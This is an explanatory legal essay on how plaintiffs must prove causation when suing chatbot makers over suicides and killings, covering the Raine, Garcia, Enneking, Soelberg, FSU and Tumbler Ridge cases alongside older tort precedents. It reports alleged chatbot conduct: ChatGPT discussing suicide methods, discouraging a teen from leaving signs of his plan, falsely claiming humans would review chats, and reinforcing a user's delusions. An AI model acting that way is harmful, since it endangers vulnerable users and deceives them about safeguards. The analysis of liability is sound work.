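In the 1920s a taxi in Washington State struck and severely injured Harvey Arsnow. He sued, the trial ended without a verdict, and he died by suicide soon afterward. His widow argued that the injuries had led to his death. Whitener (2026) recounts in *Scott v. Amazon.com* that the state's highest court rejected her claim in 1930 because she could not show that his injuries had made him act in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse.

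Arsnow might well have lived if the taxi had missed him, so the accident could have been a but-for cause of his death. But the court's rule was about responsibility. A later Washington decision described suicide as "a voluntary willful choice", which made the person who died responsible for it.

Besides the exception for an uncontrollable impulse, courts made one for people whose job was to prevent the suicide. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a Washington hospital argued that a patient's suicide attempt cut off its responsibility for his injuries. The hospital lost because it had known he was at risk and had a duty to protect him from that danger. According to FindLaw, a trial judge in a more recent Nevada case described the majority rule as excusing doctors when the patient was not in their control.

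The exception for hospitals depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a careful person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. The user's age affects this, because a company that lets children sign up can expect some of them to be impulsive or easily influenced. It is also harder to call a 14-year-old's act a free and informed choice than a 48-year-old's. If a jury divides the blame, American law generally judges a child's conduct against what a careful child of the same age would do. However, the suicide rule can still apply when the user was under 18, and adults' families can sometimes overcome it.

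### Nevada and Washington

In June 2025 Nevada's Supreme Court held that the suicide rule was not a complete defense to malpractice, according to Bergquist's summary, *Bourne vs. Valdes, M.D* (2025). The case concerned the suicide of a patient whose doctor had allegedly prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs and stopped another too abruptly. By October the court had dropped the rule for all suicide cases, according to *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), a post on Bernabe Torts, a law professor's blog. According to the post, the rule still prevails nationally, although more courts are abandoning it.

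Washington's decision in *Scott v. Amazon.com* is closer to the chatbot cases because it involves a technology company. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a product they had bought on Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon had known since 2018 that customers were using the product this way, recommended other items that would help, and deleted reviews in which grieving relatives warned about it.

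Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the case before anyone had heard evidence, so the judges had to assume that the allegations were true. Justice Whitener compared the case to *Hunt* because Amazon had allegedly known of the risk before making the sales. In February 2026, the state's Supreme Court held that the suicides did not automatically defeat the claims, and that a jury should decide whether the suicides were foreseeable.

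Bernabe Torts' *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026) describes this as a rejection of the suicide rule, but Whitener wrote more narrowly that the 1930 decision "does not control here". Justice Mungia agreed with the result but wanted to overturn the rule. He argued that people who end their lives act under overwhelming pain, and that a decision made under duress isn't ordinarily voluntary under the law.

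Where the suicide rule no longer applies, a claim can still fail on causation. The law firm Dechert (2024) reports that the judge in *McCarthy v. Amazon*, an earlier federal suit over the same kind of sale, reasoned that better warnings could not have prevented the deaths because the buyers wanted the product for its known danger. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because people often start using them for homework or companionship, and a warning might have led them or their parents to end that use.

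Neither state's decision binds California courts, which have the largest group of ChatGPT cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court adopted much the same rule as Washington's for careless acts, but allowed claims against people who intentionally caused severe distress that led to a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

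OpenAI could argue that it owed its users no more than those counselors did. The families can reply that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide, not just of failing to help. People generally have a duty not to make a danger worse, even if they have no duty to rescue anyone from it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that months of manipulation by the app's characters had led to his suicide. According to legal filings cited by Middle Tennessee State University, Setzer died moments after receiving a message from the chatbot. The timing is relevant, but it doesn't show what he would have done without the message.

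On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She also dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia described wasn't outrageous enough. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway kept Google in the case because of its alleged involvement in developing the underlying language model.

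The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' free-speech rights. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

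Like the Washington judges, Conway was deciding whether the allegations would be enough if true. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether they were true. *Garcia* therefore helps later plaintiffs on the law, especially on whether they can sue over a chatbot's design, but it is not evidence that chatbots cause suicides.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the Raine family's lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the family's account of Adam's chats with ChatGPT. He began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late fall he was telling it that he found the thought of suicide calming, and it allegedly assured him that many anxious people feel this way, without encouraging him to get help. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later discussed methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note and, hours before he died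 on April 11, 2025, gave him feedback on his preparations.

In one exchange especially relevant to causation, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the full transcript supports this account, the chatbot discouraged him from doing something that could have saved his life. Jurors would still have to decide whether he would otherwise have left the evidence out and whether his family would have found it in time.

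The complaint also accuses OpenAI of loosening its rules:

| Date | ChatGPT's rule on suicide and self-harm, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse outright |
| May 8, 2024 | Give users "a space" to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation", but do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 12, 2025 | No longer "disallowed content"; "take extra care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm |

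The lawyers say that the May 2024 instructions contradicted each other and that OpenAI wrote them to keep people using the product. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI wrote them because someone who confides a suicidal thought and gets only a refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. Finding out whether the change made users safer would require comparing what happened to people under each version of the rules, because the wording alone can't show it.

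The complaint also alleges that after the February change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also grew about tenfold, so self-harm may have taken up roughly the same share of his conversations as before. He could have used the chatbot more because of the looser rule or because he was getting worse. The discussions of methods allegedly began in January, so the February change didn't start them.

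OpenAI has data that could help distinguish these explanations. If the new rule applied to every user from the same date and drew distressed people into longer conversations, many other users' conversations should have lengthened at about the same time.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI relies on the same chats. According to the court filing reported by Bloomberg Law, Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts and other major risk factors for several years before he used it. If so, ChatGPT did not create his suicidal thoughts, although it could have made him more likely to act on them. The recent deaths of his dog and grandmother, which the complaint says he told the chatbot about, may also have contributed.

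This history helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. Adam had apparently lived with such thoughts for years, so something may have changed in the spring of 2025, and his heavy use of ChatGPT is one possible cause. He also told ChatGPT about his history, which was a reason for it to treat him as a high-risk user. Clearer evidence of an earlier illness in the chats therefore makes it easier for his parents to argue that his death was foreseeable.

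### The coordinated California cases

Adam's parents filed their suit in San Francisco. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for their cases to be handled together with the Raine case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a legal blog post, five of the eight cases involve deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three plaintiffs survived and are suing over psychological harm.

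By February 2026 there were twelve cases from four counties, which San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a judge could take charge of the group, which delayed even the Raines' suit, the oldest.

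Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and decide legal questions that the cases share. Each plaintiff must still prove specific causation separately, because one user's chats can't show why another user died.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits apparently still had no trial date and no ruling on causation. A federal judge has separately let a suit over the Soelberg deaths, a killing and a suicide, proceed alongside a state case, Courthouse News Service reported.

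A major dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, and California courts have ruled both ways on whether online platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families must prove causation either way, but if OpenAI wins this point, they lose their strict liability claims and would also have to show that the company was careless.

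One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. He says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, a figure that KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* also reports. That count is evidence of what Mathias and ChatGPT discussed, but it doesn't show how the discussion affected him. The suit also says the subject arose after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius.

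Mathias died about six months after OpenAI announced that its models had become much better at handling conversations about suicide. The lawyers who sought coordination had argued that the original eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. A jury could find that version defective without deciding anything about the one Mathias used.

### What a safeguard says about the company

A company that builds a safeguard against suicide presumably knows that some of its users are at risk. Such knowledge helps plaintiffs in states where foreseeability now decides whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation. But knowing that some of several hundred million users are suicidal is different from knowing that a particular user is. In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI had this more specific knowledge because its systems detected how serious Raine's conversations were, and that the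 systems did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

Safeguards can also show that prevention was feasible. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Law reported. This shows that OpenAI could make its chatbot refuse some requests, but not that it could reliably recognize suicidal intent, which people often express indirectly. Character.AI announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, which could suggest that it was able to offer them sooner. A federal jury might never hear about them, though, because federal rules restrict evidence of later fixes.

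A safeguard's failure can be evidence of a defect. OpenAI has admitted that its protections can weaken in long conversations, so its product sometimes doesn't work as intended. Still, a safeguard that misses one case in a thousand may be as good as anyone could build, and requiring perfection would penalize companies for trying to protect users. A family would have a stronger claim if OpenAI knew of a better design and chose not to use it.

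The suit over Joshua Enneking, who died at 26 in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT told him about a safeguard that did not exist. ChatGPT said that if he described imminent plans, human reviewers would see the conversation and could involve the police, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by his mother's lawyers. He reportedly spent hours providing those details on the day he died. OpenAI's post of that August supports one part of this account, because it said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

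If the rest is true, the false promise could have contributed to his death, because someone who believes help is on its way has less reason to call anyone else. His mother would still have to show that he relied on the promise and would otherwise have sought help, or that police would have reached him in time.

### Would a working safeguard have saved the user?

Some safeguards are much more likely than others to prevent a death. The table uses invented probabilities for a teenager who is in immediate danger while talking to a chatbot. Each column assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

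| Safeguard | It works as designed | It interrupts the plan | The teenager survives the crisis | All three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a hotline number | 95% | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Refuses dangerous help | 95% | 40% | 70% | 27% |
| Alerts a parent | 90% | 85% | 75% | 57% |

On these figures, only the missing parental alert would meet the civil standard by itself. A family that could prove only that the hotline message failed to appear would show a defect but still lose. If a careful company would have had all three safeguards, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would have saved the teenager is about 71 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a teenager determined to get past one safeguard may also get past the others.

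The third step matters because interrupting an attempt is useful only if the person survives afterward. In his *Scott* opinion, Mungia cited research suggesting that many people realize immediately after an attempt that they don't want to die. According to the families, all four people in that case sought help or otherwise showed that they wanted to survive. That is reason to think an interruption can save a life, but the odds will differ from person to person.

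OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times makes it less likely that another referral would have helped. This is a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT should have shown him a hotline number more often, but a poor one to a claim that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods or that OpenAI should have contacted his parents.

The referrals also suggest that the system detected danger many times and continued the conversation. A jury could see this as persistence in offering help or as repeated failure to do anything more effective. The number of referrals is small compared with his use of the product, which the complaint puts at more than 300 chats a day by April, but most of those chats may not have called for a referral.

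A jury's view of the referrals could depend on the messages around them. Ayanian recounts that Zane Shamblin, 23, indicated to ChatGPT hours before he died that it was time to end his life, and that it allegedly replied with a farewell telling him he "did good". Few jurors would give much weight to an earlier hotline number after reading a message like that. But if a transcript showed 100 referrals, consistent refusals and repeated pleas to talk to a parent, jurors would have good reason to doubt that the chatbot had caused the death.

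### Does breaking the rules excuse the company?

OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use, including the ban on minors using ChatGPT without a parent's permission. The lack of permission doesn't explain how he died. It might matter if his parents, when asked, would have refused or watched his chats more closely, but OpenAI would need evidence of that. The rule also shows that the company expected minors to use its product.

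In California, a manufacturer can avoid strict liability by proving that a misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse is therefore not a complete defense. OpenAI would struggle to argue that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, because it had written instructions for handling them and built software to detect them. Its terms of use also suggest that it foresaw them, since companies rarely prohibit uses they have not anticipated.

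Misuse can still reduce what a company pays. California juries can divide responsibility, so if a jury put a family's loss at $10 million and assigned the user 20 percent of the fault, the defendants would owe $8 million. Many people will find it distasteful to assign fault to someone who died by suicide. Mungia nonetheless favored applying Washington's ordinary rules on shared fault, which would let families recover something instead of nothing.

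Amazon's harder objection in *Scott* was that there is no principled way to say how many customers must misuse a product before a shop should stop selling it. Whitener replied that Amazon could raise misuse as a defense later in the case, which postpones the question. Shops sell kitchen knives and painkillers although everyone knows that some people will harm themselves with them.

Chatbots differ from those products in two ways. The families in *Scott* alleged that the product had no legitimate household use. ChatGPT has many, so withdrawing it would deprive its other users of far more. But a chatbot company's software processes every message as it arrives and can respond differently when one suggests danger, whereas a shop can't see what a customer does with a purchase at home. The company could therefore have a duty to respond carefully without having to withdraw the product from everyone.

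### Could liability discourage companies from looking?

If families can win only by proving that a company detected the danger, the company may be better off not looking for it. Suppose 100 users a year would die by suicide without screening, and their families would win 10 cases because they could seldom prove that the company knew. Screening would save 50 of those users, but it would also create records that let families win 15 of the remaining 50 cases. The company would lose five more cases a year even though it had saved 50 lives.

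Courts can remove this incentive not to screen by asking what a careful company would have detected. If families could also win 30 percent of their cases against a company that chose not to screen, the company would lose 30 cases without screening and 15 with it. Negligence law already allows this, because a defendant can be liable for a danger it should have known about.

In *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argues that Amazon's extensive customer data helps it predict how people will use products, and that it shouldn't exploit this data for profit while disclaiming responsibility for predictable harm. The argument is strongest against a chatbot company that already analyzes conversations for its own purposes, such as showing advertisements, and weaker against one that protects its users'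 privacy by collecting little data.

A duty to monitor chats would also have drawbacks. Screening produces false alarms, and a company that feared lawsuits might call the police or a parent too readily. A teenager who expects that may stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else. Nobody yet knows how often this would happen, so courts can't assume that the strictest monitoring would save the most lives.

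## What does it take to link a technology to a killing?

People who blame a technology for a killing usually claim either that the product encouraged or helped the killer, or that the company knew of the danger and should have warned someone. In 2001 a Wyoming jury held the maker of an antidepressant mostly responsible for three killings and a suicide, but judges have dismissed suits against video game makers and social media companies. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a killing. In the largest group of chatbot cases, which concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the families must show that a call to the police would probably have stopped the attack eight months later.

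### Why the bar is higher than for suicide

Judges often treat a deliberate crime, such as a killing, as a superseding cause, which means that others who contributed to the harm are not liable for it. The main exception is a crime that the defendant should have foreseen. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby door broken after several muggings may owe damages to the next victim, even though the mugger is also to blame.

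Mass killings are also too rare for statistics to show whether chatbots make them more likely. If one person in ten million commits one each year, then by the formula used earlier for suicide, researchers would have to follow about 245 million people in each group for a year to detect a doubling of that rate among chatbot users. Detecting a doubling of the suicide rate would take 270,000 people in each group. Homicide as a whole is common enough to study this way, but nobody has yet done so for chatbot users.

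The intent to kill can have many sources, including a grievance, an illness, an ideology or another person. An investigator has to explain both why the killer became violent and why they chose these victims, and a chatbot may have affected only one of these.

### Two claims that need different proof

Plaintiffs who claim that a product encouraged or assisted a killing must show that it affected what the killer wanted or was able to do. They need not show that the company knew about that particular user, because a design that reinforces delusions in thousands of people could be defective even if no employee ever read a conversation.

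A failure-to-warn claim doesn't require the product to have influenced the killer. If staff at a company read a customer's detailed plan for a massacre in an online notebook and told no one, the victims could sue the company even though the notebook didn't cause the massacre. To win, they would have to prove that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that the law required it to act, and that a warning would probably have prevented the deaths.

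The same evidence can strengthen the claim that a company should have called the police and weaken the claim that its chatbot encouraged the killing, or the reverse. A user who arrives with a finished plan probably didn't get the idea from the chatbot, but the plan gives the company a clearer reason to call the police. If a chatbot spends months talking a hesitant person into violence, the evidence of encouragement may be strong even though there was little to report until near the end.

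### Two antidepressant trials

In September 1989 Joseph Wesbecker shot eight people dead at a printing plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and then killed himself. He had started taking the antidepressant Prozac about a month earlier. In *Fentress v. Eli Lilly*, survivors and relatives argued that the drug had made him violent and that Lilly, its manufacturer, had hidden the risk. Lilly's lawyers pointed to his long history of mental illness, his anger at his employer and the guns he had bought before he started the drug. In 1994 the jury sided with Lilly by nine votes to three.

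That verdict is poor evidence about Prozac because the two sides had agreed on payments before the jury voted. The judge, John Potter, had allowed the plaintiffs to show jurors evidence that Lilly had failed to report injuries from another of its drugs, and he came to suspect a secret deal after they never used it. Kentucky's highest court let him investigate, and the official record now lists the case as settled.

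Donald Schell, a 60-year-old from Wyoming, took the antidepressant Paxil for two days in February 1998 before killing his wife, his daughter, his baby granddaughter and himself. In *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham*, the jurors found separately that Paxil can cause some people to commit suicide or homicide (general causation) and that it had done so in this case (specific causation). They assigned 80 percent of the fault to the company and 20 percent to Schell, which reduced an $8 million award to $6.4 million.

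The family had evidence that most plaintiffs in such cases lack. The killings came very soon after the first dose, Schell had no record of violence, and he had reacted badly to a similar drug years before. Their expert had also examined the company's unpublished studies, in which some healthy volunteers became agitated on Paxil. The company blamed Schell's depression, but depression could not explain the reaction of volunteers who were not depressed. Still, evidence that a drug causes agitation falls well short of showing that it causes murder. One jury's verdict doesn't establish that Paxil causes killings, but it does show that a killer's own guilt doesn't necessarily rule out the company's liability.

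### Games, a murder manual and social media

In December 1997 Michael Carneal, 14, shot and killed three fellow students at a school near Paducah, Kentucky. The victims' parents sued companies that made or distributed violent video games, a film and pornographic websites. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case before anyone had heard evidence. Judge Danny Boggs reasoned that millions of people play such games and very few shoot their classmates, so the companies could not have foreseen the shooting. He also treated Carneal's decision to shoot as a superseding cause.

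The first of these reasons is about foreseeability and doesn't refute causation. A product can harm one user in ten million, even if it is hard to design a game around a risk that small and even harder to identify that player in advance.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered research on violent video games and struck down a California law banning their sale to minors because it restricted speech. Justice Scalia wrote that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. Cartoons had shown similar effects. The studies measured aggression rather than killings, and the state had to meet a much stricter test than a plaintiff in a civil suit does. The decision therefore shows that the evidence was too weak to justify a ban, but it doesn't establish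 that the games were harmless.

The victims' families did better in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). James Perry, a hired killer, had murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse after buying a manual for contract killers. The families could show that he had followed many of its instructions closely. Paladin, the publisher, moved for a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected any book. To get that ruling, it stipulated, for that motion only, that it had intended criminals to use the manual and that the manual had helped Perry. The appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect someone who deliberately helps a murderer, and it sent the case back for trial. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the manual.

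The stipulation was decisive because it supplied intent, normally the hardest element to prove, although the judges added that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing. Paladin accepted those facts to test a legal argument, so it would be a mistake to read the stipulation as a confession outside that legal setting.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had recommended its posts to other users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and nobody alleged that it had used their services to plan the attack.

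Families of the ten Black people murdered at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 alleged a closer link. The gunman had written that he formed his beliefs mostly on the internet, and the families argued that social media algorithms had fed him racist material because it kept him watching. A killer's account of his own motives can be self-serving or wrong, but most plaintiffs don't have even that evidence. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the claims against the social media companies. The majority held that Section 230 protected the companies, and that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations if they counted as the companies' own speech. The dissenters saw the algorithms as a product design. Because the majority relied on legal protections, its rulings are little evidence either way on whether the posts helped cause the murders.

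ChatGPT composes each reply for one person, whereas a game or a book gives everyone the same material and a social media company mostly distributes what other people wrote. Section 230 is therefore a weaker defense for OpenAI, and ChatGPT's help can be as specific as the user's questions. But OpenAI forbids violent uses and trains its models to refuse them, which makes it hard to show the deliberate assistance that Paladin conceded. Victims may have to show something close to that intent if judges decide that chatbot output is protected speech; otherwise, they may need to prove only carelessness or a defect.

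### When a company must warn

People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else's crime. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

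*Tarasoff* also shows why claims about causation need caution. The psychologist warned the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

The duty to warn may not apply when a threat doesn't identify a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a boy who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood because he had not threatened an identifiable child. California later passed a law that limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A suit over a school attack could therefore fail if the attacker never named the school.

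### The Soelberg suits

After months of conversations with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their Connecticut home and then killed himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that people were spying on him and persuaded him that his mother wanted him dead.

His estate says the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The same complaint describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", which suggests he was already vulnerable. That doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. General paranoia wouldn't explain why he turned on his mother. If the logs show that the chatbot introduced or strengthened the idea that she was plotting against him, they would link ChatGPT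 to this victim in particular. Severe delusions would also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that his crime was a free choice that relieved the company of responsibility.

OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because the estate of his mother, Adams, was suing in a California state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He noted that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The company may also have known about one risk and not the other. Seeborg ruled only on procedure and did not test any of the allegations.

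### Florida State University

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In August 2026, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that the chatbot encouraged the shooting. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

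If OpenAI is right about what it knew, the failure-to-warn claim is weak, but the claim that ChatGPT assisted the gunman could still stand. The second claim depends on what ChatGPT told him, whether he used the information, and how easily he could have found it elsewhere. An answer he could have quickly found with any search engine probably made little difference. Encouragement, or advice tailored to his plan, would be more serious.

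Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, then filed the state's civil suit on June 1 (The News Service of Florida, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). In September, the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). That request mainly concerns future danger, so a judge could rule on it without deciding what caused the two deaths.

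### Tumbler Ridge: what happened

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police and that management decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to BetaKit, for *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that it had banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

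The two sides disagree about how that decision was made. The victims allege that the system had flagged "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. In their suits, they say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes a statement by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent planning.

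Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 25 people were wounded.

In October, US authorities charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington State, with conspiring in the murders. They allege that he communicated with Van Rootselaar for six months before the attack, gave her advice and money, and helped her keep the plan secret. They also say he tried at times to talk her out of it but never contacted the police, according to ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026). A grand jury has indicted Bryant, The Canadian Press reports in *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler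 Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). An indictment requires only probable cause, so these remain allegations.

If the six-month figure is right, Bryant's contact with her began around August 2025, about two months after OpenAI banned the first account, so it can't explain the messages that alarmed the reviewers in June. Bryant could still have turned a violent fantasy into a plan, but so could ChatGPT, her illness or something nobody has yet discovered.

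### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defense

Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI in California in April. Thirty more people, including students and teachers, joined them in early September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month. By November there were 41 suits, and the local school district was also a plaintiff.

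OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. The victims replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs. On November 18 OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it does books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

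The free-speech argument applies more naturally to what ChatGPT wrote than to OpenAI's decision not to call the police, so the dispute over duty matters more to the failure-to-warn claim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on California's rule for therapists and argues that ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

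OpenAI's point is correct but may not be enough. *Tarasoff* rested on the therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient, and a court could decide that a company has a comparable relationship with a user whose violent messages its staff examine. This comparison is difficult for Stacey because therapists are trained to assess patients and do so in person, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only text. He may also have to show that the victims were identifiable, which depends on what Van Rootselaar wrote in June 2025.

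### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

Even if the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to make a report, the families must still show that a report would have set off a chain of events that prevented the deaths.

| Link | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that weakens it, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes a report | Staff discussed one, and the company says it would refer the same account today | OpenAI says the account did not meet its rules at the time |
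| The police act on it | Police had dealt with her before and had once confiscated a gun | No police officer has publicly said what the force would have done with this report |
| She loses access to weapons | She allegedly took guns from the family's safe, which officers could have asked about | She allegedly had a gun that police had once confiscated; police have withheld details |
| The attack does not happen | A visit could also have led to treatment or closer supervision | She had eight months to find other weapons or make another plan |

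The first link has by far the best evidence. O'Leary wrote in OpenAI's February letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She therefore conceded that a company could reasonably choose to report an account like this one, but not that the law had required it.

On the second link, according to *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026), police documents describe Van Rootselaar as having mental health problems and a fascination with firearms. Officers who already knew her might have taken a report more seriously, or they might have decided that it contained nothing new. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from a dangerous person, but descriptions of violent scenarios might not have persuaded a judge in June.

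The third link depends on the weapons, and the public knows little about them. Bryant told investigators that Van Rootselaar stole guns and ammunition from her family's safe and hid them in her room, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). If so, officers might have prevented the attack by persuading the family to store the guns elsewhere. But the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had once confiscated the rifle named in that headline, which suggests that removing a gun isn't always a lasting solution. The head of the RCMP has refused to release details during the investigation, as Bronskill (2026) reported in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*.

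The last link is the most speculative. Many people planning an attack may give up after a police visit, but others may only become more careful. Bryant allegedly advised her on secrecy and could have helped her replace lost weapons.

If the court assumes that OpenAI made the report, the chance of preventing the attack by this route is

$$P(\text{police act}) \times P(\text{weapons removed} \mid \text{police act}) \times P(\text{attack prevented} \mid \text{weapons removed}).$$

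If each of these is 80 percent, the chance is 51 percent, just enough for a civil verdict. If each is 70 percent, the chance falls to 34 percent. Other routes to prevention, such as treatment or a worried parent, would raise it. The province says in its complaint that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). That is very likely true, but the province must show that the call probably would have prevented it.

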